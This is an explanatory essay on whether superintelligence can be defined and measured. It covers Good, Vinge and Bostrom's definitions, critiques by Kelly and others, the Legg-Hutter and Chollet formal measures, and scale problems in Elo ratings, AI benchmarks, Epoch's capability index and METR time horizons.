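# Can superintelligence be defined, and does faster thinking bring proportionate results?

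## What do people mean by superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Most people use the word to mean a computer system, though the definition would also fit an enhanced human brain or an extraordinarily well organised group. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a machine that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can do. Many of the largest AI companies have made AGI a target for the coming decade, and in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask what would come after AGI. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), writers cause confusion by using AGI, superintelligence and the older word "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

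### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than the name "superintelligence". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition became famous because Good then argued that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

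A machine that only calculated quickly would not meet Good's 1965 definition, which covers all intellectual activities. Good wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while man had the advantage in imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Many later readers encountered Good's passage through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought it could arrive in four ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge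 closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working.

Vinge based his prediction largely on speed. Animals adapt to problems hardly faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution. Vinge reasoned that a mind able to run such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and humanity. Yet he called a merely accelerated human mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more profound. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

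The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has reworded it over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the late 1990s, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's short 2009 essay *Superintelligence* defines it as one that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The version most people quote, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, is a mind that goes far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because this version refers to humans rather than the best human brains, it sets a lower bar than the earlier two if read strictly, although most readers seem to take it in the stronger sense.

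*AI as IA* (2025) quotes more of the passage, which shows that Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone. The definition takes no position on how anyone would build such a mind or whether it would be conscious. Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences. *AI as IA* gives two examples, neither of which is a superintelligence in the full sense: Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

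The 2014 book divides the full sense into three forms. Speed superintelligence is a system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Running ten thousand times faster than the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. Even at ten thousand times, the outside world would look almost frozen to it. Bostrom describes a dropped teacup sinking towards the carpet for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds and would seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

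Collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. An example is an Earth with present-day technology and a million times today's population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

A quality superintelligence is a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains the idea as he does, by comparing humans with other animals. Giving a chimpanzee more time, or more chimpanzees to work with, would not enable it to do algebra.

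Any one of these systems could in time develop the technology to build the other two, so in the long run they could all carry out the same tasks. Bostrom calls this their indirect reach. Each system's direct reach, meaning what it could do straight away, depends on the task.

### Three claims behind one word

None of these definitions specifies whom the machine has to outperform. People use "superintelligence" to make at least three different claims, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

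The most modest definition is that a superintelligence outperforms any single person. Good's phrase "any man however clever" sets only this standard, as does Bostrom's comparison with the best human brains. A machine could meet it and still be less capable than a university or an industry, because organizations can do things no individual can do alone, such as design an airliner.

A much stronger claim is that a superintelligence is better than all of humanity together. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises the curve of machine capability in Bostrom's book. A machine passes the human level, a single system later becomes as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and it reaches "strong superintelligence" only after that. Genewein and colleagues set the bar between one person and all of humanity. Their AGI matches the median human at most cognitive tasks. Their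 superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, it would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of skilled work within a year. A group that large is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation.

The third claim is that a superintelligence could do anything, and do it quickly. This claim is easiest to find in fiction, such as Ian McDonald's story *Verthandi's Ring*, which describes intelligence as an energy to which "all other physical laws must eventually kneel". Vinge came fairly close to making it seriously in an essay. He wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely happen in the next century, and that the change might be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope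 of control". The essay also imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods", but as a dream about obedient machines, not a forecast.

The clearest statement by a leading defender is in Bostrom's 2009 essay: "All sorts of theoretically possible technologies could be developed quickly by superintelligence." His examples include medical nanotechnology, the uploading of minds and self-replicating probes that colonise space. In one scenario, the machine itself goes from roughly human level to "radical superintelligence" within weeks or hours. Because the technologies must be "theoretically possible", the claim is about pace. A superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics, but it would soon have whatever they allow.

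Critics tend to state the claim more bluntly than its supporters do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses today's technology "prophets" of pushing a story in which a "God-like" superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it.

Many people who take superintelligence seriously reject the idea that it would be omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues write that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation would still limit it. They add that AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to cure ageing, upload brains or rearrange matter with tiny robots. Bostrom's 2009 list includes both uploading and nanotechnology, so people who all expect machines to surpass us disagree about what those machines could do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,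 studies mathematical models in which AI capability rises to infinity by a fixed date, but doubts that anyone working in the field believes this would actually happen, since something would stop the process first. Ord nevertheless thinks that AI systems that help to build their successors might be extremely dangerous.

Refuting the idea of a godlike machine therefore leaves the two weaker claims untouched. But this third claim shouldn't be dismissed as a straw man, because when Bostrom writes "quickly", he says something definite about how fast new technology can be developed once the thinking is good enough. That can be compared with how people actually develop technology.

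The choice between these claims now matters in practice, because in some fields AI has already done work that would make any person famous. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI has also found and checked nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so a system that can settle a hard problem in mathematics can still miss a standard they set at the level of the median human. Some commentators now write that superintelligence has arrived, and that the strange part is how little daily life has changed. Others keep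 the word for something far stronger, as Genewein and colleagues do when they require a machine that outperforms an entire research field. Much of this disagreement is about what the word means, and there is little dispute about the machines themselves.

### Faster bakers and slow ovens

"Faster" needs to be defined as carefully as "better". *Superintelligence 5* compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

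Suppose a cake takes 30 minutes of work by hand and then 60 minutes in the oven. The batter has to be mixed before it is baked, so the cake has a *serial time* of 90 minutes. Serial time is the total length of the steps that must happen one after another, however many workers there are. Ten bakers with ten ovens can make ten cakes in those 90 minutes. This is *parallel work*, and it brings a *proportionate gain* because ten times the input produces ten times the output. But the nine extra bakers would barely shorten the wait for a single cake.

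If a single baker's hands moved ten times as fast, the handwork would take 3 minutes instead of 30, but baking would still take 60. The cake would be ready in 63 minutes instead of 90, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even with hands a million times as fast, it would take slightly over 60 minutes, and no hand speed could make the whole task more than 1.5 times as fast. The oven is the *bottleneck*, the part of the task that does not get faster when the other parts do and so limits the speed of the whole.

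Some mental tasks also involve waits that faster thinking can't shorten. *Superintelligence 5* supposes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. The claim about ten people seems right, but the claim about the faster person holds only if web pages also load ten times faster. The post also suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it need not split the task or spend effort on communication. It allows one possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge, but partly withdraws it because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

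The writer Kevin Kelly makes a much stronger version of the point about ovens. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he objects that faster human thought could not speed up progress much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes.

Adding more minds may also bring less than proportionate results. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader pointed out that the world may now have a thousand times as many composers as Vienna trained in its great age, but does not have a thousand Mozarts. The reader blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so much new work, however many people produce it. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. A third, who had worked on graphene, said that each experiment had been far more complicated than the one before. The first reader had gone through four lists of significant advances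 and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another participant objected that such counts show the decline but not its cause, and knew of no ready evidence that would decide between the explanations. All of the explanations count against the assumption that 700,000 Einsteins would produce 700,000 times as much physics as one.

Two questions remain. The first is whether "greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields" can be made precise enough to test. Kelly would doubt it, because he denies that intelligence has a single scale. The second is whether more or faster thinking brings proportionate results, or whether progress is limited by physical processes that thinking can't speed up.

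## Can "smarter than any human" be given a definition?

Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. Many technical people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a superintelligence louder still. But science has no measurement that would rank the eight animals Kelly lists, among them an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and combines that memory with other abilities that are weak by human standards. Kelly sees every mind as a combination of this kind, and expects AI to add stranger ones that are different from us without being "above" us.

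The line-up shows that some pairs of minds have no clear order, but other pairs may still have one. Few people would hesitate to call a gorilla smarter than an oyster. Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do. That prediction must mean something if it can come true or fail, so Kelly has in effect supplied a definition: a mind is smarter than any human if it does everything we do, and does it better.

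Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that a system's score on an intelligence scale would depend heavily on how the scale was built. A researcher could sort thinking into types of task, weight each type, and combine a system's scores into one number. The system might score 3.56 on this "Model X" but get a very different number on a Model Y that is about as plausible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore reject the familiar picture in which AI advances from narrow programs to the human level and then to superintelligence. They expect "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things and worse than us at others, sometimes within a single field. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. The two philosophers don't treat such mistakes as proof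 of stupidity, since people fall for optical illusions.

There is some evidence for a single scale. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) compares it to physical fitness. People who run well probably also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a general fitness factor would appear in their results. That factor would help to rank people, but a very fit person still couldn't cope on the surface of Venus, and the factor would be no use for comparing an athlete with a forklift truck. IQ tests have the same weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average without having the broad abilities that such a score suggests in a person.

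Using one word for so many abilities can also hide gaps in an argument. One critic of Bostrom's 2014 book finds three meanings of "intelligence" in it: the ability to do most or all of the mental work people do, a single quantity that can go up or down, and skill at predicting and planning. Bostrom argues that an AI could improve itself faster and faster, which makes most sense if intelligence is a single quantity. He expects the resulting AI to be good at everything from hacking to persuasion, which follows only if intelligence means broad ability. He also thinks it could devote itself to making paperclips. The critic finds that believable in a pure planner, but not in a mind that can also write poetry and question its own goals, so no single meaning makes all of these steps likely.

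This demand for clarity is fair, but it proves less than it seems to. Self-improvement depends on the machine's skill at designing AI, not on a single quantity, since an AI could get better at several abilities at once. A clever machine could also keep a goal like making paperclips, just as plenty of clever and reflective people have held on to terrible goals. But Bostrom does need a reason to expect that a machine skilled at designing AI would also acquire the other abilities, and he can't get that from the word "intelligence" alone.

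Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, goes further in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams argues that nothing in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence closely enough for anyone to prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it, and that abbreviations such as AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) only make it sound like a technical concept. Adams would rather discuss the limits of AI in terms of the hardness of problems, which has an exact mathematical meaning. The claim about theorems is too strong, because researchers have defined a version of intelligence mathematically and proved theorems about it, but some of those theorems support Adams's suspicion.

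In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman", because the word means "human, but more so". It fits Superman, who loves, grieves and doubts as people do and also has greater powers, but we don't use it for a cheetah just because it outruns us. Vallor also asks what counts as a task when the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter narrows the list to economically valuable work, which leaves out playing with your child. The objection to the word can be met by saying "more capable than any human" instead, since Bostrom's definition covers performance and takes no position on consciousness. The question about tasks is harder to avoid, because someone has to choose which tasks a definition based on performance includes.

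### Winning every event

A decathlon needs a points table because different athletes win different events, so someone has to decide how many centimetres of long jump are worth a second in the 400 metres. If one athlete won all ten events, the judges wouldn't need the table to pick the winner. The same reasoning answers the complaint that the weights are arbitrary. One mind *dominates* another if it does at least as well at every task on a list and better at one or more. A machine that beats every person at every task may score differently under Model X and Model Y, but it will rank first under both.

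The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 100. The top row shows the best human score on each task, and these scores may come from four different people.

| | Proving theorems | Writing software | Forecasting | Negotiating | Average, equal weights | Average, negotiating counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 | 70 |
| Machine A | 85 | 80 | 75 | 90 | 82.5 | 85 |
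| Machine B | 99 | 98 | 97 | 40 | 83.5 | 69 |

Machine A beats the human record at all four tasks, so it stays ahead of the humans under any weighting of the tasks. Machine B is far better than people at three tasks and far worse at negotiating. With equal weights, it has the highest average in the table, but if negotiating counts for half and the other three tasks share the rest equally, it drops to last place. Neither machine dominates the other, because each does better on at least one task. We therefore can't say which is "smarter" without specifying what the machine is for.

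The critics' examples all resemble machine B, so the dispute is about whether anyone will ever build a machine like A. Kelly thinks nobody will, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a "do everything" mind can't match specialised ones. He points out that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class do. But a machine can beat every human at every task without matching the specialists, as machine A does even though it loses to machine B at three tasks out of four. Specialists are also easier to combine in software than in machinery. A single system can pass a chess position to one program and a legal question to another, whereas joining a crane to a sewing machine has little use. The system would still have to recognise which specialist a problem needs, and many real problems need several at once.

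Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that any system will outperform us at virtually everything. They think we will probably keep some strengths as long as machines are built differently from us, and they mention interpreting everyday scenes and manual dexterity as still difficult for AI. They may be right. But this is a forecast that no machine will meet the definition, and it could be wrong only if the definition made sense.

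### A score over every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of tasks by including every task that a computer could set. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

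An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether it is a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or challenge fits this pattern. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

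Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, and **Υ** (upsilon) is its score.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment. **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", which plays much the same part as a choice of programming language.
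- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the definition.

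If there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collects half the possible reward in each would score about 0.20. A specialist that collects all the reward in the most complex environment and none in the other two would score about 0.03. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that only records which actions have led to reward. AIXI has the highest score. It is an ideal agent that considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its probability and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

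No one can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest possible would mean checking all the shorter programs, some of which run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter accept this because they set out to define intelligence, not to build a test for it. They suggest that a practical test could sample environments and use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. A bigger problem for defining "smarter than any human" is that nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter suspect it might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

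The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of every environment by no more than some fixed number of bits, but if that number is 20, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change how agents rank, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

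Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter described an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. They then set the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9 per cent of the total. Every agent that starts with the lucky action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. A similar method works for longer patterns of behaviour, using an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. With the right reference machine, a program that does nothing can come as close as you like to the top score. AIXI, the best possible agent on one reference machine, can come close to the bottom on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely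 subjective".

These examples are rigged, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The measure might still work if someone could say which machines are natural. One researcher tried to identify them by how easily each machine can simulate the others, but the method turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that translate easily into some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The ranking therefore depends partly on a choice for which nobody has a neutral rule, which is the problem of Model X and Model Y in mathematical form. Leike and Hutter's result doesn't prove, however, that two sensible reference machines would disagree about a physicist and a chess program.

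Superintelligence can't be defined as dominance over humans in every environment, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents act differently at some point, there is always an environment that rewards one of them forever for its choice at that point and gives the other nothing. However capable a machine is, some conceivable environment rewards what a person would do and punishes the machine for doing anything else, so a machine can dominate people only on a limited list of tasks.

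### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. According to these theorems, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. For example, suppose a program sees the first three digits of each of the sixteen possible strings of four zeros and ones, and guesses the last. Any three digits are followed by 0 in one string and 1 in another, so every guessing rule is right for eight of the sixteen strings, the same as random guessing on average.

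If this ruled out machines that are smarter than people, it would also rule out people who do better than coin flips. The weak point is the condition that every problem counts equally. Most of the problems in that average have no pattern, but the world is full of patterns. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight.

The theorems do show that every learner relies on assumptions about its data and does well only where those assumptions fit. Chollet gives the example of people finding routes on a map. They are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, which resembles the navigation our ancestors had to do, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the crudest methods a computer can use. So anyone who calls one mind smarter than another has to specify the tasks. The theorems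 put no limit on how far a machine could outperform people at real-world problems.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet takes this as his starting point. He sees no sense in a universal scale and wants researchers to say which tasks they mean, then measure machines against people on those. He also objects to performance as a measure because developers can "buy" skill, an objection that applies to dominance as well. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, even a crude program can score highly on a task its makers knew about in advance and still be unable to handle anything else. OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

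Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills within a given range of tasks. If we leave out some averaging, each task adds the following amount to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The value is how much the person measuring cares about the task, and the skill is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and what worked during practice. It is zero if repeating what worked is enough. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained at the start, and experience is the amount of new and relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems have the same priors of 0.1, face the same generalisation difficulty and reach the same skill, but one needs 0.1 of experience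 and the other needs 0.9. The denominators, priors plus experience, are 0.2 and 1.0, so the more efficient learner scores five times as high.

The distinction matters in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard to memorise. Systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and a ranking by accuracy alone would not show that difference.

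Under this definition, too, a machine could be smarter than any human. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he saw no reason to treat human efficiency as the maximum, though in 2026 he argued that there is an upper bound. But the definition shares some weaknesses with Legg and Hutter's. Its "value" term is a weight, which Chollet says is subjective. Priors, experience and difficulty all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The puzzles serve as a practical substitute, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The paper also points out that a system can exceed an educated adult at tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still do very badly at ARC.

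People also disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the definition. Legg and Hutter leave out the efficient use of computing power. They imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person, and argue that nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does, however, favour agents that learn quickly from data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues that the everyday idea of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, but that efficient learning is surely one sign of it.

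The right definition depends on what one wants to know. A cure for a disease is just as useful however much training the machine needed to find it, so performance is the better guide to what a machine can do for or against us today. Chollet's definition is the better guide to how a machine would cope with something nobody has prepared it for, such as a new branch of physics. Universal intelligence is useful for comparing simple programs once everyone has agreed on a reference machine, but we can't use it to find where the human level lies.

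### What "nearly all" leaves open

The clearest definition anyone has given of "smarter than any human" is outperforming every human at every task on a stated list. Most definitions of superintelligence require slightly less than that. Bostrom's, for example, covers "virtually all domains of interest". Some allowance is necessary because humans will always keep some advantages over machines, such as remembering what their own childhoods felt like.

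Unlike dominance, "virtually all" requires us to weight the tasks. Suppose a machine beats the best humans at 97 tasks out of 100, and negotiating is one of the three it loses. Someone then splits negotiating into 50 narrower tasks, such as buying a house or freeing a hostage, and the machine loses at each of them. It now wins 97 tasks out of 149, or 65 per cent, although the machine hasn't changed.

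A list of the machine's defeats would therefore be more informative than a percentage. A machine that loses to people only at tasting wine and recalling family holidays would be superintelligent for almost any purpose. One that loses only at planning years ahead might have a shorter list but be much less able to run a company or a war. A claim that a machine beats every human should also include what tools the people had, how long each side could take and how much it could spend, because a person with a calculator multiplies far better than one without.

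## Can intelligence above the human level be measured?

If a machine beats every person at every task on a list, we can rank it above us, but we can't tell from the ranking how far above. An *ordinal* scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only an order. Diamond scores 10 and corundum 9 because diamond scratches corundum, but the one-point gap doesn't measure how much harder diamond is. On a *cardinal* scale, such as a thermometer's, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. To say "twice as much", we also need a zero that isn't arbitrary. Twenty kilograms is twice as heavy as ten, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes.

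Anyone who says that a superintelligence would be "ten times smarter" than us is assuming that intelligence has a scale like the one for weight. Most of the debate about measuring intelligence is about what to measure. Ord points to a problem that gets much less attention. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to decide what number to give each one.

### Ten times better at chess

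Chess has better numbers than almost any other mental activity. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. As Ord explains, a rating is really the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. If one player has three times the strength of another, the odds of winning are three to one. The standard formula turns a lead in rating points into odds:

odds of winning = 10^(lead ÷ 400)

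A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76 per cent chance of winning, if we ignore draws. A lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1. The table shows an invented chess program that gains 400 points with each new version.

| | Elo rating | Strength compared with version 1 | Chance of beating version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Version 2 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Version 3 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
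| Version 4 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Progress looks steady in the first column, sharply accelerating in the second and nearly complete in the third, though all three describe the same games. Ord notes that some papers describe the improvement in chess programs as only linear, when they could just as well have called it exponential.

Version 4 is 1.6 times better than version 1 by rating, 1,000 times better by strength and about 2 times better by the chance of winning. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, every prediction would stay the same, but the 1.6 would become 1.4. Strength seems a better measure because it has a real zero, a player who never wins, but its ratios depend on the length of the contest. A player with odds of 10 to 1 in a single game has odds of about 42 to 1 in a best-of-three match, so a change in the tournament rules would turn "ten times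 better" into "42 times better".

"Ten times smarter" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a scale, whereas "ten times faster" already has one because time is measured from zero in fixed units. One way to compare intelligence is to ask how much longer people would need to do the same work, or how many of them it would take. Genewein and colleagues do this when they compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. But the method works only where enough people with enough time would eventually succeed. It gives no figure for problems that humans could never solve, which Bostrom's quality superintelligence is supposed to handle.

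The choice of scale also affects claims about an intelligence explosion. Progress that speeds up on one scale can slow down on another, and any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line on a suitably chosen scale. Changing the scale can also change whether growth is "exponential" or "faster than exponential". Ord finds that growth to infinity by a certain date is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a measure of capability reaches infinity by that date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that grows without limit whenever the first one does.

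### Tests with a top score

Most AI benchmarks give the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, so they have a top score. Models have come close to it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93 per cent without cheating.

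The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam as a much harder test. When Phan and colleagues presented it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

That score can rise by only another 26 points, however capable AI becomes. Full marks would put a machine above any single person on this kind of question, since nobody is an expert in all the subjects. But people wrote the questions and knew the answers, so the exam can't measure how far a machine has gone beyond what humanity already knows. Nor could it show which of two machines with full marks was more capable, just as an arithmetic test for seven-year-olds couldn't separate a schoolteacher from a great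 mathematician.

An exam made of unsolved problems would have no such ceiling, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that no person has thought of. It would still be a poor measure, because open problems differ so much in difficulty that solving twenty isn't twice the achievement of solving ten.

### Joining the tests together

The research organisation Epoch AI deals with ceilings by linking many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places models and tests on the same scale and can estimate a model's score even if it has taken only some of the tests.

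In its simplest form, the method treats a test like an opponent at chess. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and got 50 per cent. Model C has taken only a hard one and got 90 per cent. Model B has taken both, with 95 per cent on the easy test and 50 per cent on the hard one. B's odds of a right answer are 19 to 1 on the easy test and even on the hard one, so moving from the easy test to the hard one divides the odds by 19. C's odds on the hard test are 9 to 1, so on the easy test they should be 9 × 19, or 171 to 1. A's odds on the easy test are even, so we can compare A with C although they have never answered the same question.

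Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with a margin of error of about 152 to 158. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is 13 per cent higher, but it doesn't mean the model is 13 per cent more intelligent, because the index, like Elo, has an arbitrary zero. If a model got everything right on every test, the index could place it only somewhere above the hardest one, and Epoch AI would need harder tests to tell how far above.

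Epoch AI also found that the top score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. On a different measure, the time horizon developed by the testing organisation METR, progress sped up by 40 per cent in October of that year. Both changes came around the time AI companies began to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size depends on the measure used.

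### What an infinite time horizon would mean

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of computer tasks. It then finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the system completes about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours, however long the system takes.

Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be ten times as long as another, but the system with the longer horizon isn't necessarily ten times as capable. A system with a fixed 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work will complete half of all 69-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 69 hours. If that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the horizon rises to 693 hours, but the success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 99 to 99.9 per cent. If the chance falls to zero, the system never fails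 and its horizon is infinite.

Ord uses this kind of case to warn against reading too much into a curve that shoots upwards. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of routine professional computer work in the benchmark, however long the task. It might still be worse than a person at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, which the benchmark doesn't test. Another system might be far more capable even at computer work, by solving harder problems or using much less computing power.

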